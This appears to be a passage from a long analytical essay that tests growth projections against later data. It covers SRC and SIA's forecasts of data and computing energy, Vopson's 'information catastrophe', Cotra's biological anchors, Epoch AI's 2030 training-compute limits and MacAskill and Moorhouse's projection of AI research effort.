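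Part of this gap may come from different definitions. A sensor can produce raw data that its device discards immediately, as happens with the detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, and IDC would not count most of that. Discarded data also uses no storage or network capacity. SRC and SIA wanted researchers to find ways to reduce sensor data by a factor of 100,000 before passing it on. That would cut a million zettabytes to 10 zettabytes, about as much as the world's fixed and mobile networks carried in 2025. Physicists already achieve a larger reduction at the Collider, though with equipment far too expensive for an ordinary sensor.

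### Storage and communication

SRC and SIA expected the world to start generating more data than it could store and communicate around 2022. But by Hilbert and López's figures, people had long produced more than they could store. The world's storage could have held less than 1% of the information that people sent or broadcast in 1986, and 16% in 2007. IDC estimated the world's storage capacity at 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, about a tenth of the data created that year. The shortfall causes few problems because most of the data are temporary, such as copies of a film that a viewer is streaming.

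SRC and SIA also wrote that sending all the world's stored data would take less than a year in 2020 but at least 20 years in 2040. This would require storage to grow much faster than communication. Hilbert and López had found that two-way communication was growing faster than storage. At 2007 traffic levels, sending everything in storage would have taken about four and a half years. If storage capacity has grown as IDC expected, it was about 16 zettabytes in 2025. Fixed and mobile networks carried about 9.5 zettabytes that year, so sending everything would have taken less than two years. It would take less time if networks ran at full capacity.

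The projection for stored data in 2040 ranges from $10^{24}$ to $10^{28}$ bits, and even the starting point is uncertain. Zhirnov (2021), who was chief scientist of the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), put stored data at $10^{22}$ bits in 2018 in *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*. Four months earlier, Zhirnov's slides in the Semiconductor Industry Association and SRC's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) had given $10^{23}$ bits for 2016. Extending Hilbert and López's trend gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ for 2018. From Zhirnov's lower figure, reaching the bottom of the range requires growth of 23% a year, the same as Hilbert and López's rate for storage, and reaching the top requires 87%.

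SRC and SIA warned that storing this much data in flash memory could use up the world's supply of silicon. They gave one picogram as the weight of a bit in "ultimately scaled" flash memory and calculated that $10^{26}$ bits would need about $10^{10}$ kilograms, but multiplying their numbers gives $10^{11}$. Manufacturers have since gone below one picogram per bit by stacking memory cells hundreds of layers deep. Recent chips hold about 20 billion bits per square millimetre, or roughly 0.09 picograms of wafer per bit.

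At that density, storing $10^{24}$ bits would take about six years of the world's present wafer production, and storing $10^{28}$ bits about 60,000 years. The warning is therefore sound for the upper part of the range, but few people would pay to store so much. Much of the world's data is on hard disks and tape, which don't store bits in silicon.

### Energy for computing

According to SRC and SIA, the energy used by general-purpose computing was doubling about every three years, or growing 26% a year, while world energy production grew about 2% a year. If computing uses a share $s$ of the world's energy now, the number of years until it uses all of it is

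$$t = \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\ln 1.26 - \ln 1.02} \approx 4.7 \, \ln(1/s)$$

A share of 1% in 2020 would reach 100% in about 22 years, which is close to Zhirnov's claim that computing would need more than the world's energy production by 2040. But he estimated that computing used about $10^{18}$ joules in 2018, only 0.17% of the world's energy. Starting from that share, computing would take 30 years to reach 100%, in 2048. The date depends much less on the starting share than on the growth rate, since a sixfold error in the share moves the date by only eight years.

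SRC and SIA expected energy use to rise even though each switch in a processor uses less and less energy. Their reason was a formula that Zhirnov fitted to processors from 1971 to 2019:

$$I = k \, b^{\,p}, \qquad p \approx \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Here $I$ is the number of instructions a processor carries out per second, $b$ the number of times its bits switch per second, and $k$ a constant. The formula implies that $b$ grows as $I^{1.5}$. A processor ten times as fast therefore needs $10^{1.5}$, or about 32, times as many bit switches per second, and each switch would have to use about 1/32 as much energy to keep the power constant.

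SRC and SIA admitted that nobody clearly understood why $p$ had this value, which made it risky to rely on the formula for other chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2021), a set of answers to questions from a webinar, acknowledges that the formula already failed for graphics chips. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy working out which instructions it can run at the same time. Programs for graphics chips specify this in advance, so these chips use less energy for the same performance.

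The long-range numbers also contradict each other. SRC and SIA projected nearly $10^{44}$ bit transitions in 2050, and Zhirnov put the number for 2018 at $10^{35}$. That is a billionfold increase, but energy use that doubled every three years would grow only about 1,600-fold over the same period. Each transition would then have to use nearly 200 times less energy than Landauer's limit, the minimum needed to erase a bit.

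Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) reports a more modest claim by participants at the 2019 workshop on computing, that $10^{21}$ FLOP/s might be the first milestone in computing speed that current technology cannot reach. That is about 450 times LineShine's speed in the 64-bit arithmetic used for supercomputer rankings. A million H100s would have that peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and the chips alone would draw 700 megawatts.

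### What has happened to energy use

Nobody regularly measures the energy that all the world's computers use. The best record is for data centres. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2020 that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of only 6%, while their computing output grew more than sixfold. SRC and SIA plotted this estimate on their own chart. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts data-centre electricity use at 415 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. That 17% growth is fast, but at that rate electricity use would take 4.4 years to double. Data centres still use only about 0.3% of the world's energy.

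The Plan's measure is wider because it includes computers outside data centres. Zhirnov's $10^{18}$ joules is about 280 TWh, and doubling that every three years would give 1,400 TWh in 2025. Seven billion phones, each using one 15 watt-hour charge a day, would need about 40 TWh a year, and two billion PCs at 75 kilowatt-hours each would need 150 TWh. Adding these to the IEA's figure gives 675 TWh, roughly half what the Plan implies. This rough estimate leaves out some devices, but it also includes cooling and AI chips, which don't belong in a trend for general-purpose computing.

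### Judging a projection of something that cannot happen

SRC and SIA did not expect computing to use all of the world's energy. Their chart has another line, labelled "market dynamics limited", on which energy use flattens because people stop adding computing capacity. If demand kept growing faster than efficiency, electricity bills would rise until more computing was no longer worth the cost. SRC and SIA also wanted to avoid this outcome, and proposed a new kind of computing that would let capacity keep growing without a matching rise in energy use.

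A projection that leads to an impossible result implies that the trend must break, so it isn't refuted, as an ordinary forecast would be, when that result doesn't happen. It can still be wrong about the growth rate before the break, or about what will cause the break. The Plan's energy projection overestimated the growth rate, since data centres' energy use grew by less than 26% a year both in the 2010s and in 2025. Energy use was nearly flat until 2018, mainly because operators ran more programs on each server and moved work to larger, more efficient sites. This happened without a new kind of computing or a halt in demand. SRC and SIA were right that computing's energy use could grow much faster than the world's energy supply, as it has in recent years.

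The millionfold goal was also far larger than the projection required. At the Plan's growth rates, a 68-fold improvement beyond the existing trend would have kept computing's share of world energy constant from 2020 to 2040. A millionfold improvement would have kept it constant for 65 years.

SRC and SIA had an interest in making the problem look large. In *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020), they called a failure to invest in this research the greatest risk to the industry. Their numbers may still be right, but this interest is a reason to check them before repeating them. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) cited SRC for a projection that the data generated would be more than 1,000 times what humans can consume. That is the ratio of the Plan's 2032 sensor output to the input of all human senses, so it depends on 45 trillion sensors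 producing several megabits per second each. Kaarsberg (2024), in slides for the same department, presented the doubling of semiconductor energy use every three years as a fact about 2010 to 2020. Working backwards from Zhirnov's figure at that rate gives 44 TWh for all the world's general-purpose computers in 2010. This is less than a quarter of Masanet and colleagues' estimate for data centres alone, although their estimate includes cooling.

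The industry's priorities have since changed. Clarke reports in *Sustainability key to semiconductor roadmap for the chiplet era* that SRC added a 212-page roadmap for three-dimensional chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025) set a target of running AI models 100 to 1,000 times as fast, mainly by improving memory bandwidth, cooling and the connections between chips. Designers can measure these bottlenecks on existing machines, so it will be easier to tell whether the research has succeeded.

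### Vopson's "Information Catastrophe"

In *The Information Catastrophe*, Vopson (2020) projected the growth of data over centuries. He started from an IBM estimate that the world produces 2.5 quintillion bytes a day, or $7.3 \times 10^{21}$ bits a year, and assumed a constant growth rate. He then calculated when the accumulated bits would outnumber the atoms on Earth, about $10^{50}$, and when creating each year's data would take more power than the 18.5 terawatts the world now uses. He used Landauer's limit for the energy per bit.

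| Growth per year | Years until bits outnumber atoms | Years until data need all of today's power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,000 | 4,500 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 918 |
| 20% | 340 | 246 |
| 50% | 150 | 110 |

At Landauer's limit, a year's data would initially need only about 21 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about two metres. The dates therefore depend almost entirely on the growth rate. Vopson's starting figure came from a book published in 2012, and IDC's estimate for 2020 is about 70 times as high. Using IDC's estimate instead would bring the power limit only 23 years closer at 20% growth, whereas reducing growth to 5% would delay it by almost 700 years.

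Vopson's limit is centuries away and the Plan's is only decades away, largely because Vopson assumed perfect technology. Real chips use thousands of times the minimum energy for each switch, and computers switch trillions of times for every bit of new data. If he had started from Zhirnov's $10^{18}$ joules, growth of 20% a year would have reached today's world energy use in about 35 years. His calculation shows that such growth can't continue for 250 years even with ideal machines, but it doesn't help predict when the growth will stop. Vopson noted that the amount of data could level off if population growth or the spread of technology did.

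Vopson's physical assumptions are also less certain than his arithmetic. He assumed that creating a bit requires the same minimum energy as erasing one. He also used his own hypothesis that a stored bit has a tiny mass, which no experiment has confirmed. From this, he calculated that half of the Earth's mass would consist of digital information after about 495 years of 20% growth. But growth would reach his own power limit after 246 years, so it would have to stop long before the 495-year mark unless people found far more energy.

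## Projections of computing power for training AI, made in 2020 and 2024

Two other projections cover the training of AI models, which SRC and SIA's energy trend for general-purpose computing left out. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a projection to 2100 of how much computing a developer could afford for one training run, to estimate when AI might transform the world. In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute, the total FLOP used to train one model, could keep growing at its recent pace until 2030.

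### Comparing computers with the brain

Earlier forecasters had asked when a computer would be as fast as a brain. In 1997 Hans Moravec estimated the brain's speed from the retina, which he thought people understood well enough to imitate. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges or motion about ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions per check, so matching the retina takes $10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$ instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes $10^{14}$ instructions per second. Moravec predicted that cheap computers would reach this speed in the 2020s, and Nvidia's $2,000 RTX 5090 did so in 2025, if one of its 32-bit operations counts as an instruction.

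In 1999 Ray Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020. Measured by the RTX 5090's 32-bit speed, $1,000 still buys about 1/400 of that computing power.

Joseph Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, compared several such methods in 2020. Most of his estimates lie between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and saw a less than 10% chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s.

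Carlsmith's estimate applies only if somebody has the right software, which may be very hard to create. An H100 does about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, so by his central figure the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 20 million brains. That is a poor guide to what they could do, because a chip can do nothing until somebody has written or trained a program for it. Cotra therefore estimated how much computing it would take to produce such a program.

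### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra began with the computing that a developer could afford to put into one training run in a given year. She adjusted it for better algorithms, so that all amounts are in FLOP as the algorithms of 2020 would have used them:

$$\text{affordable FLOP} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{dollar}} \times \text{dollars per run} \times \text{gain from algorithms since 2020}$$

She then compared this amount, for each year up to 2100, with a probability distribution for the FLOP needed to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The probability that somebody could train such a model by a given year is the share of the distribution that falls below the affordable amount for that year.

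According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold fall. She also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a cap. Spending on the largest training run, which she put at about $1 billion in 2025, would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP.

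The requirement was much harder to estimate. Cotra used the brain and its evolution as reference points, which she called anchors:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computing as a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 65% for all three horizons |
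| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She left the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are too low.

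For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about $10^{21}$ ancestors were alive at any time and that an average one had the nervous system of a nematode worm. If such a worm does $10^4$ FLOP/s and evolution took a billion years, or $3 \times 10^{16}$ seconds, the total is $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain does in 32 years, or a billion seconds, which is $10^{24}$ FLOP at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher. She reasoned that human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones, and that a low requirement would imply a good chance that existing systems were already transformative. She took human-designed learning to be about 300 times worse than the brain's, citing comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that appears in Astral Codex Ten's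 *Open Thread 422*, objects that those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they contain little information about the algorithms of 2020.

The neural-network anchors carry most of the weight. They multiply the model's computing per second of experience by the length of experience needed for one useful piece of feedback (the "horizon") and by the number of such pieces. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, while one that learns to plan a research project might have to wait for months. Cotra's central model did about $10^{16}$ FLOP per second of experience and, according to a comment on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, needed about 22 trillion data points. With a horizon of $3 \times 10^4$ seconds, or about nine hours, this gives

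$$10^{16} \times 3 \times 10^4 \times 2.2 \times 10^{13} \approx 7 \times 10^{33} \text{ FLOP}$$

which is within a factor of five of her median for the medium horizon. A horizon 1,000 times as long makes the requirement 1,000 times as large, and Cotra considered the choice of horizon her largest source of uncertainty.

A rough calculation shows why Cotra's median date was around 2050. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ FLOP in 2020, and 12 halvings of the price by 2050 would raise this to $4 \times 10^{20}$. One per cent of American GDP would then be about $500 billion, enough to buy $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. If algorithms were also 100 to 1,000 times as efficient, the training run would be equivalent to between $2 \times 10^{34}$ and $2 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, close to the median for the medium horizon. Her full model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before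 2050 and 78% before 2100.

Cotra released the model as *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020 and warned that many of its inputs were uncertain. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also cautioned on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method does not identify a most likely year.

### How Cotra's assumptions have fared

Her forecast of computing itself was very accurate for 2025. One billion dollars at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar buys $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025.

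She expected much slower growth after that. With spending doubling every two years (1.4× a year) and the price of compute halving every 2.5 years (1.3× more compute per dollar each year), training compute would grow about 1.9× a year. It would reach $9 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in 2030, about a twentieth of the amount that Epoch AI later found feasible.

Cotra's largest error so far is in her estimate of algorithmic progress, the part of the model she said she had spent the least time on. She assumed gains of about 1.3× a year, based mainly on one study of image classifiers. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from early 2026, cites a later estimate of 3× a year and growth of 3.6× a year in physical computing, which multiply to about 10.7× a year.

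Correcting for this changes the dates a great deal. Five years of gains at 3× a year would make Grok 4's training run equivalent to about $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. If that figure then grew 10.7× a year, it would pass the short-horizon median in 2028 and the medium-horizon median in late 2030. John Crox also got 2030 when he put newer estimates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model.

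Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the model was nearly right, since many people in the field now expect a date around 2030. But agreement with current opinion is weak evidence, because that opinion is partly based on the same trends. Ten years of algorithmic gains at 3× a year would also multiply to a factor of 59,000, far more than Cotra thought possible. Nobody can yet check the compute requirement, the most original part of her report. Training runs have clearly passed only the lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of just 5%, and they have done so without transforming the world.

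Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, identified a more general fault. The model's uncertainty was too narrow because Cotra used a distribution for the compute requirement but fixed values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve. As a result, the model assigned a probability of less than 10% to a date as early as many people now expect.

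In 2022 Cotra also revised her own forecast, moving her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and putting the chance of it arriving by 2036 at 35%. Her main reason was that AI would only need to automate AI research, because the resulting systems could then automate other work. One correction pointed to a later date. She had assumed that the data needed to train a model with $N$ parameters grows in proportion to $N^{0.8}$, but the Chinchilla study by the AI company DeepMind found that it should grow in proportion to $N$. A model 1,000 times as large would therefore need 1,000 times as much data, instead of about 250 times.

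In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated within the year, according to a summary of her post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By March, she considered her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, as she wrote on the same blog in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026).

### Epoch AI's four ceilings for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year to the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so six more years would give

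$$5 \times 10^{25} \times 4^6 \approx 2 \times 10^{29} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about 10,000 times as much as OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated separately how large a run each of four constraints would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
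| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** Meta had trained its model Llama 3.1 405B with $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each needed about 1,700 watts including other equipment and cooling, or 27 MW for the whole cluster. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit numbers to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

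$$27 \text{ MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 6 \text{ GW}$$

It then estimated how much power a developer could get. American data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW, which would reach 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15% a year. Other uses would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share, or 8 GW, for one training run.

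The 30 GW is a difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate of total capacity. If capacity grew 10% a year instead of 15%, about 12 GW would remain for AI, and if it grew 20%, about 60 GW would. Allowing for such uncertainties, Epoch AI put the power available for a single training run at 2 to 45 GW.

Epoch AI expected the largest campuses to have 1 to 5 GW of power, so a developer would probably have to spread the 8 GW run over several sites. This is possible because the sites can work on different data and only need to exchange results after each batch. Even on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre, the signal delay would be 0.11 seconds per exchange, allowing 240 million exchanges in 300 days.

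Developers could also pay for new power stations. Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power supply for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and the United States added an average of 25 GW of gas power a year between 2000 and 2010. But transmission lines take about ten years, and new plants were waiting five years for a grid connection. Epoch AI therefore excluded a large, deliberate expansion of the power supply from its estimate.

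**Chip production.** In 2024, the production of AI chips was limited by the supply of fast memory and by the process that joins memory and processor in one package. Capacity for both was growing 30–100% a year, and Epoch AI assumed the number of AI chips would grow at the same rate. Silicon wafers were not scarce, since the H100 chips planned for that year would use only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

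It then estimated how many of those chips one developer could use. A single company might own 10–40% of the total. If developers use as much computing to run last year's models as they did to train them, and the computing used for training grows 4× a year, four fifths of their computing goes to training new models. The median result was the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one run, enough for $9 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 20 million.

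**Data.** Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should have 20 tokens of data for each parameter, and training takes about six FLOP per parameter and token. With $D$ tokens, the compute is therefore

$$C = 6 \times \frac{D}{20} \times D = 0.3 \, D^2$$

The indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens, enough for a training run of about $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. A run at the target of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI looked for the rest in images and video. The Internet holds roughly ten trillion images and ten trillion seconds of video, which would add about 400 trillion tokens at 22 tokens per image or second of video.

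The figure of 22 is little more than a guess, since the evidence allowed anything from 2 to 290. Compute grows with the square of the data, which magnifies this uncertainty. Epoch AI's range covers a factor of 50 for data and more than 3,000 for compute. Epoch AI left out synthetic data, which models produce. Such data might remove the limit but could roughly double the computing needed for a run, because generating the data would take about as much computing as training on it.

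**Latency.** A neural network processes data in layers, and each layer can start only after the previous one finishes. On 2024 hardware, passing data through a layer and back took at least about 110 microseconds, even if the arithmetic took no time. Developers can process more data at once, but beyond a certain batch size the model learns little more from each batch.

Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens and a run of nine months. The largest possible model would then have 700 trillion parameters and need 14 quadrillion tokens, or about 230 million batches. Each batch could take only 0.1 seconds, which is enough for some 850 layers. Training this model would take $6 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Connections between servers are slower than those within a server, and accounting for this lowers the maximum to about $7 \times 10^{30}$ FLOP, which is still 35 times the target.

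Epoch AI concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible, with power the tightest constraint, followed by chips. The central estimate of available power, 8 GW, is only a third more than the 6 GW required, and the low end of the range would allow a run only a tenth as large. Data could be an even tighter constraint if images and video are of little use, but the estimates for data vary so widely that it is hard to rank against the other constraints.

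Saying that something is feasible is also a weaker claim than forecasting that somebody will do it. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and did not try to settle whether investors would pay for it.

### Progress by 2026

In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, extended the trends again. It projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025, in clusters costing about $200 billion, or nearly 1% of American GDP. Power demand for frontier AI would grow 2.1× a year, and the total computing capacity of installed AI chips would grow 2.3× a year.

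Training compute was on Epoch AI's trend in mid-2025. Growth of 4× a year from GPT-4's $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in March 2023 gives $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in July 2025, which matches the estimate for Grok 4. To reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP from there, training compute would have to grow about 3.8× a year until the start of 2030, or 3× a year until the end of 2030.

Growth since then can't be checked directly against this rate, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish the details and no public estimates exist of the models' training compute. At 4× a year, the largest training run would have reached about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by October 2026.

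Indirect evidence suggests that the supply of computing power is growing about fast enough. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest single AI data centre doubles every seven months. That is growth of 3.3× a year, which is between the two rates that the target requires. The computing power used for training could grow faster than this if runs were spread over several sites or made longer.

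Power would also have to grow at close to its recent rate. Pilz and colleagues put the demand of Colossus at about 300 MW in March 2025. Reaching 6 GW by the start of 2030 takes growth of nearly 1.9× a year, slightly less than the 2× they found for earlier years. If power for a run grows 2.1× a year, chips become 1.28× as efficient, runs get 20% longer and 8-bit numbers add another 15%, training compute can grow

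$$2.1 \times 1.28 \times 1.2 \times 1.15 \approx 3.7 \text{ times a year.}$$

That would bring it to the target in early 2030. But training runs can't keep getting longer for many years, because a developer who trains for more than a year will finish with outdated methods and chips.

Chips have become more plentiful than Epoch AI expected in 2024. It estimated that the world had the equivalent of 1.5 to 3.5 million H100s at the start of that year. By the end of 2025 buyers had acquired the equivalent of 20 million, which implies growth of 2.4× to 3.7× a year. Epoch AI had projected that the number of chips would grow by 30–100% a year and that each chip would be 44% faster than the year before, so that total computing power would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The 2.5× yearly growth in newly sold capacity is in the upper half of that range.

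If the installed total grows only 2.3× a year, it will reach the equivalent of about 560 million H100s by the end of 2029. A developer who could use 26% of them, as Epoch AI assumed, would have about 145 million for a single run, seven times as many as the target requires. Power therefore still looks like the tighter constraint.

Developers may choose not to build such a model even if they can. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI probably did not base GPT-5 on a substantially better pretrained model, meaning one that had learned more from existing text and other data. This is some evidence that OpenAI got more out of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Reinforcement learning also uses training compute, so the total could keep growing. But a developer can also use its chips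 to run experiments or serve customers, which does not add to the size of a training run.

### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Chip efficiency can improve for decades without more spending, but spending cannot grow much faster than the economy for that long, because it can never exceed total output. A $200 billion cluster in 2030 would cost about 0.7% of today's US GDP. If hardware costs kept growing at the 1.9× a year that Pilz and colleagues found, while GDP grew 4% a year, a single cluster would cost as much as the country's annual output by about 2038.

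Epoch AI suggests that investors might go much further than 1%, because people around the world earn about $60 trillion a year from their work, and AI that could replace much of that work would justify investments of trillions of dollars. But $60 trillion is only 300 times the cost of the 2030 cluster, and at growth of 1.9× a year, the cost would reach that amount in less than nine years.

Automation could also make the economy grow faster. Epoch AI cites economic models in which growth speeds up tenfold or more once AI replaces most human labour. A tenfold increase would raise growth from 3% a year to 30%, so spending could rise 1.3× a year without taking a larger share of output. That is still far below the recent pace of 1.9× a year, which could continue for decades only if the economy nearly doubled every year.

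Training runs can also grow for a time by using a larger share of the world's installed AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of that capacity while it lasted. Raising the share to 26% would allow a tenfold increase without new chips. If training compute grows 3.8× a year and installed capacity grows 2.3×, the share reaches 26% in early 2030.

Once this share stops rising and spending grows only as fast as the economy, most of the remaining growth has to come from cheaper computing. If spending grows 3% a year and performance per dollar grows 49%, training compute grows about 1.5× a year. Over a decade, this multiplies training compute by about 70, whereas growth of 4× a year multiplies it by about a million. Better algorithms would add further gains in both cases, though developers may find fewer of them if they have less computing power for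 experiments.

Cotra built this slowdown into her model by capping spending at 1% of GDP, a level it would have reached around 2040. She counted the cost of a single run, whereas a cluster serves many runs over several years, so the $200 billion cluster would not mean that spending had reached her cap a decade early. Epoch AI expects developing a single model in 2030 to cost billions of dollars, and Cotra's assumptions imply about $6 billion. Spending per run could therefore keep rising for some time after 2030, if developers find enough other uses for the clusters to cover their cost.

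The argument is a strong reason to limit projections over several decades, but it isn't precise about when growth will slow. In 2025, Redwood Research expected that growth in compute would probably start to slow in about four years. If revenue disappointed investors, growth could slow earlier, long before a training run cost 1% of GDP.

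## MacAskill and Moorhouse's projection of machine research effort

Cotra and Epoch AI projected how much computing developers could put into AI models. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, projected how much research such models could then do. Will MacAskill is a philosopher, and he and Fin Moorhouse wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation. They argue as follows:

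- The thinking that people put into research grows slowly, by about 4% a year.
- The thinking that AI systems could put into research grows at least 25-fold a year.
- AI will probably match the total for human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.
- From then on the total grows at close to AI's rate, because AI soon accounts for most of it.
- Technology advances faster when more thinking goes into research. Even with strongly diminishing returns, a century's worth of progress would fit into ten years.

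They consider this outcome more likely than not, provided that developers don't agree to slow down.

### Research effort and parity

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would make the same contribution. AI reaches parity when it adds as much to research as doubling the world's roughly ten million human researchers would.

They also describe parity as the point where AI systems can together do almost all the thinking that research requires. This is a stricter condition than doubling research output, which AI might do by taking over coding and data analysis while people still choose the questions and judge the results. In that case, more copies of the AI would soon run out of useful work, so the projected growth after parity only makes sense under the stricter condition.

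### Where 25-fold growth comes from

The training compute of leading models had been growing about 4.5× a year, and algorithmic efficiency about 3×. Multiplying the two gives the growth in "effective training compute", the compute a developer using the old algorithms would need to train an equally good model. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this growth down to 10× a year.

A developer can use this gain to train smarter models or to make models of the same ability cheaper to run. For a simple lower bound, they assume that all of it goes into cheaper models, and that running costs also fall tenfold a year. Prices seem to support this. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. Computing power for inference was growing about 2.5× a year, so the number of copies that could run would grow by

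$$10 \times 2.5 = 25 \text{ times a year.}$$

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the true figure to be higher. Improvements made after the main training run, which the AI company Anthropic informally put at 3× a year, would raise it to 75×. Smarter models might also be worth more than extra copies.

But the step from training costs to running costs is doubtful. A footnote in the paper derives a weaker relation from the Chinchilla rule, under which a model with half the parameters takes a quarter of the training compute. Halving the running cost therefore takes a fourfold gain in effective training compute, and a tenfold gain cuts the running cost only by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2.

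The fall in prices doesn't justify the larger figure, because prices also fall when hardware gets cheaper or competition increases. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen 5× to 10× a year. It then looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3× a year for better algorithms. Cheaper hardware should be excluded because it already contributes to the growth in inference compute. With 3× instead of 10×, AI research effort grows about 7.5× a year.

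### Scenarios and headroom

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't assume that current rates will last. They give two scenarios for the coming decade and two for the decade after parity, which might begin later:

| Growth per year | Current | Coming decade, moderate | Coming decade, rapid | After parity, conservative | After parity, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | none | 2× |
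| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 2× | 8× | 2.5× | 5× |
| Inference compute | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2.5× | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 25× | 12× | 50× | 5× | 25× |
| Effort, ten-year total | | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁴ |

The rapid and aggressive scenarios include a software feedback loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms and so becomes better at improving them further. Progress speeds up only if doubling the research effort at least doubles the efficiency of the software. Otherwise each round gains less than the one before, as with photocopiers, which saved time for the engineers who designed the next photocopier, but the effect faded almost at once. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the loop about as likely as not. Their estimate relies on data from a few narrow fields of software, such as computer vision and linear programming, which are weak evidence about AI research in general.

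The more inefficient present algorithms are, the further such a loop could go. Cotra estimates that a human brain uses $10^{24}$ FLOP to learn what it does. If a future model needed $10^{29}$ FLOP to match a person, algorithms could improve 100,000-fold before they learned as efficiently as a brain. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the limit to be much further away, partly because a lifetime supplies perhaps a ten-thousandth of the data that would be ideal for training a network the size of the brain.

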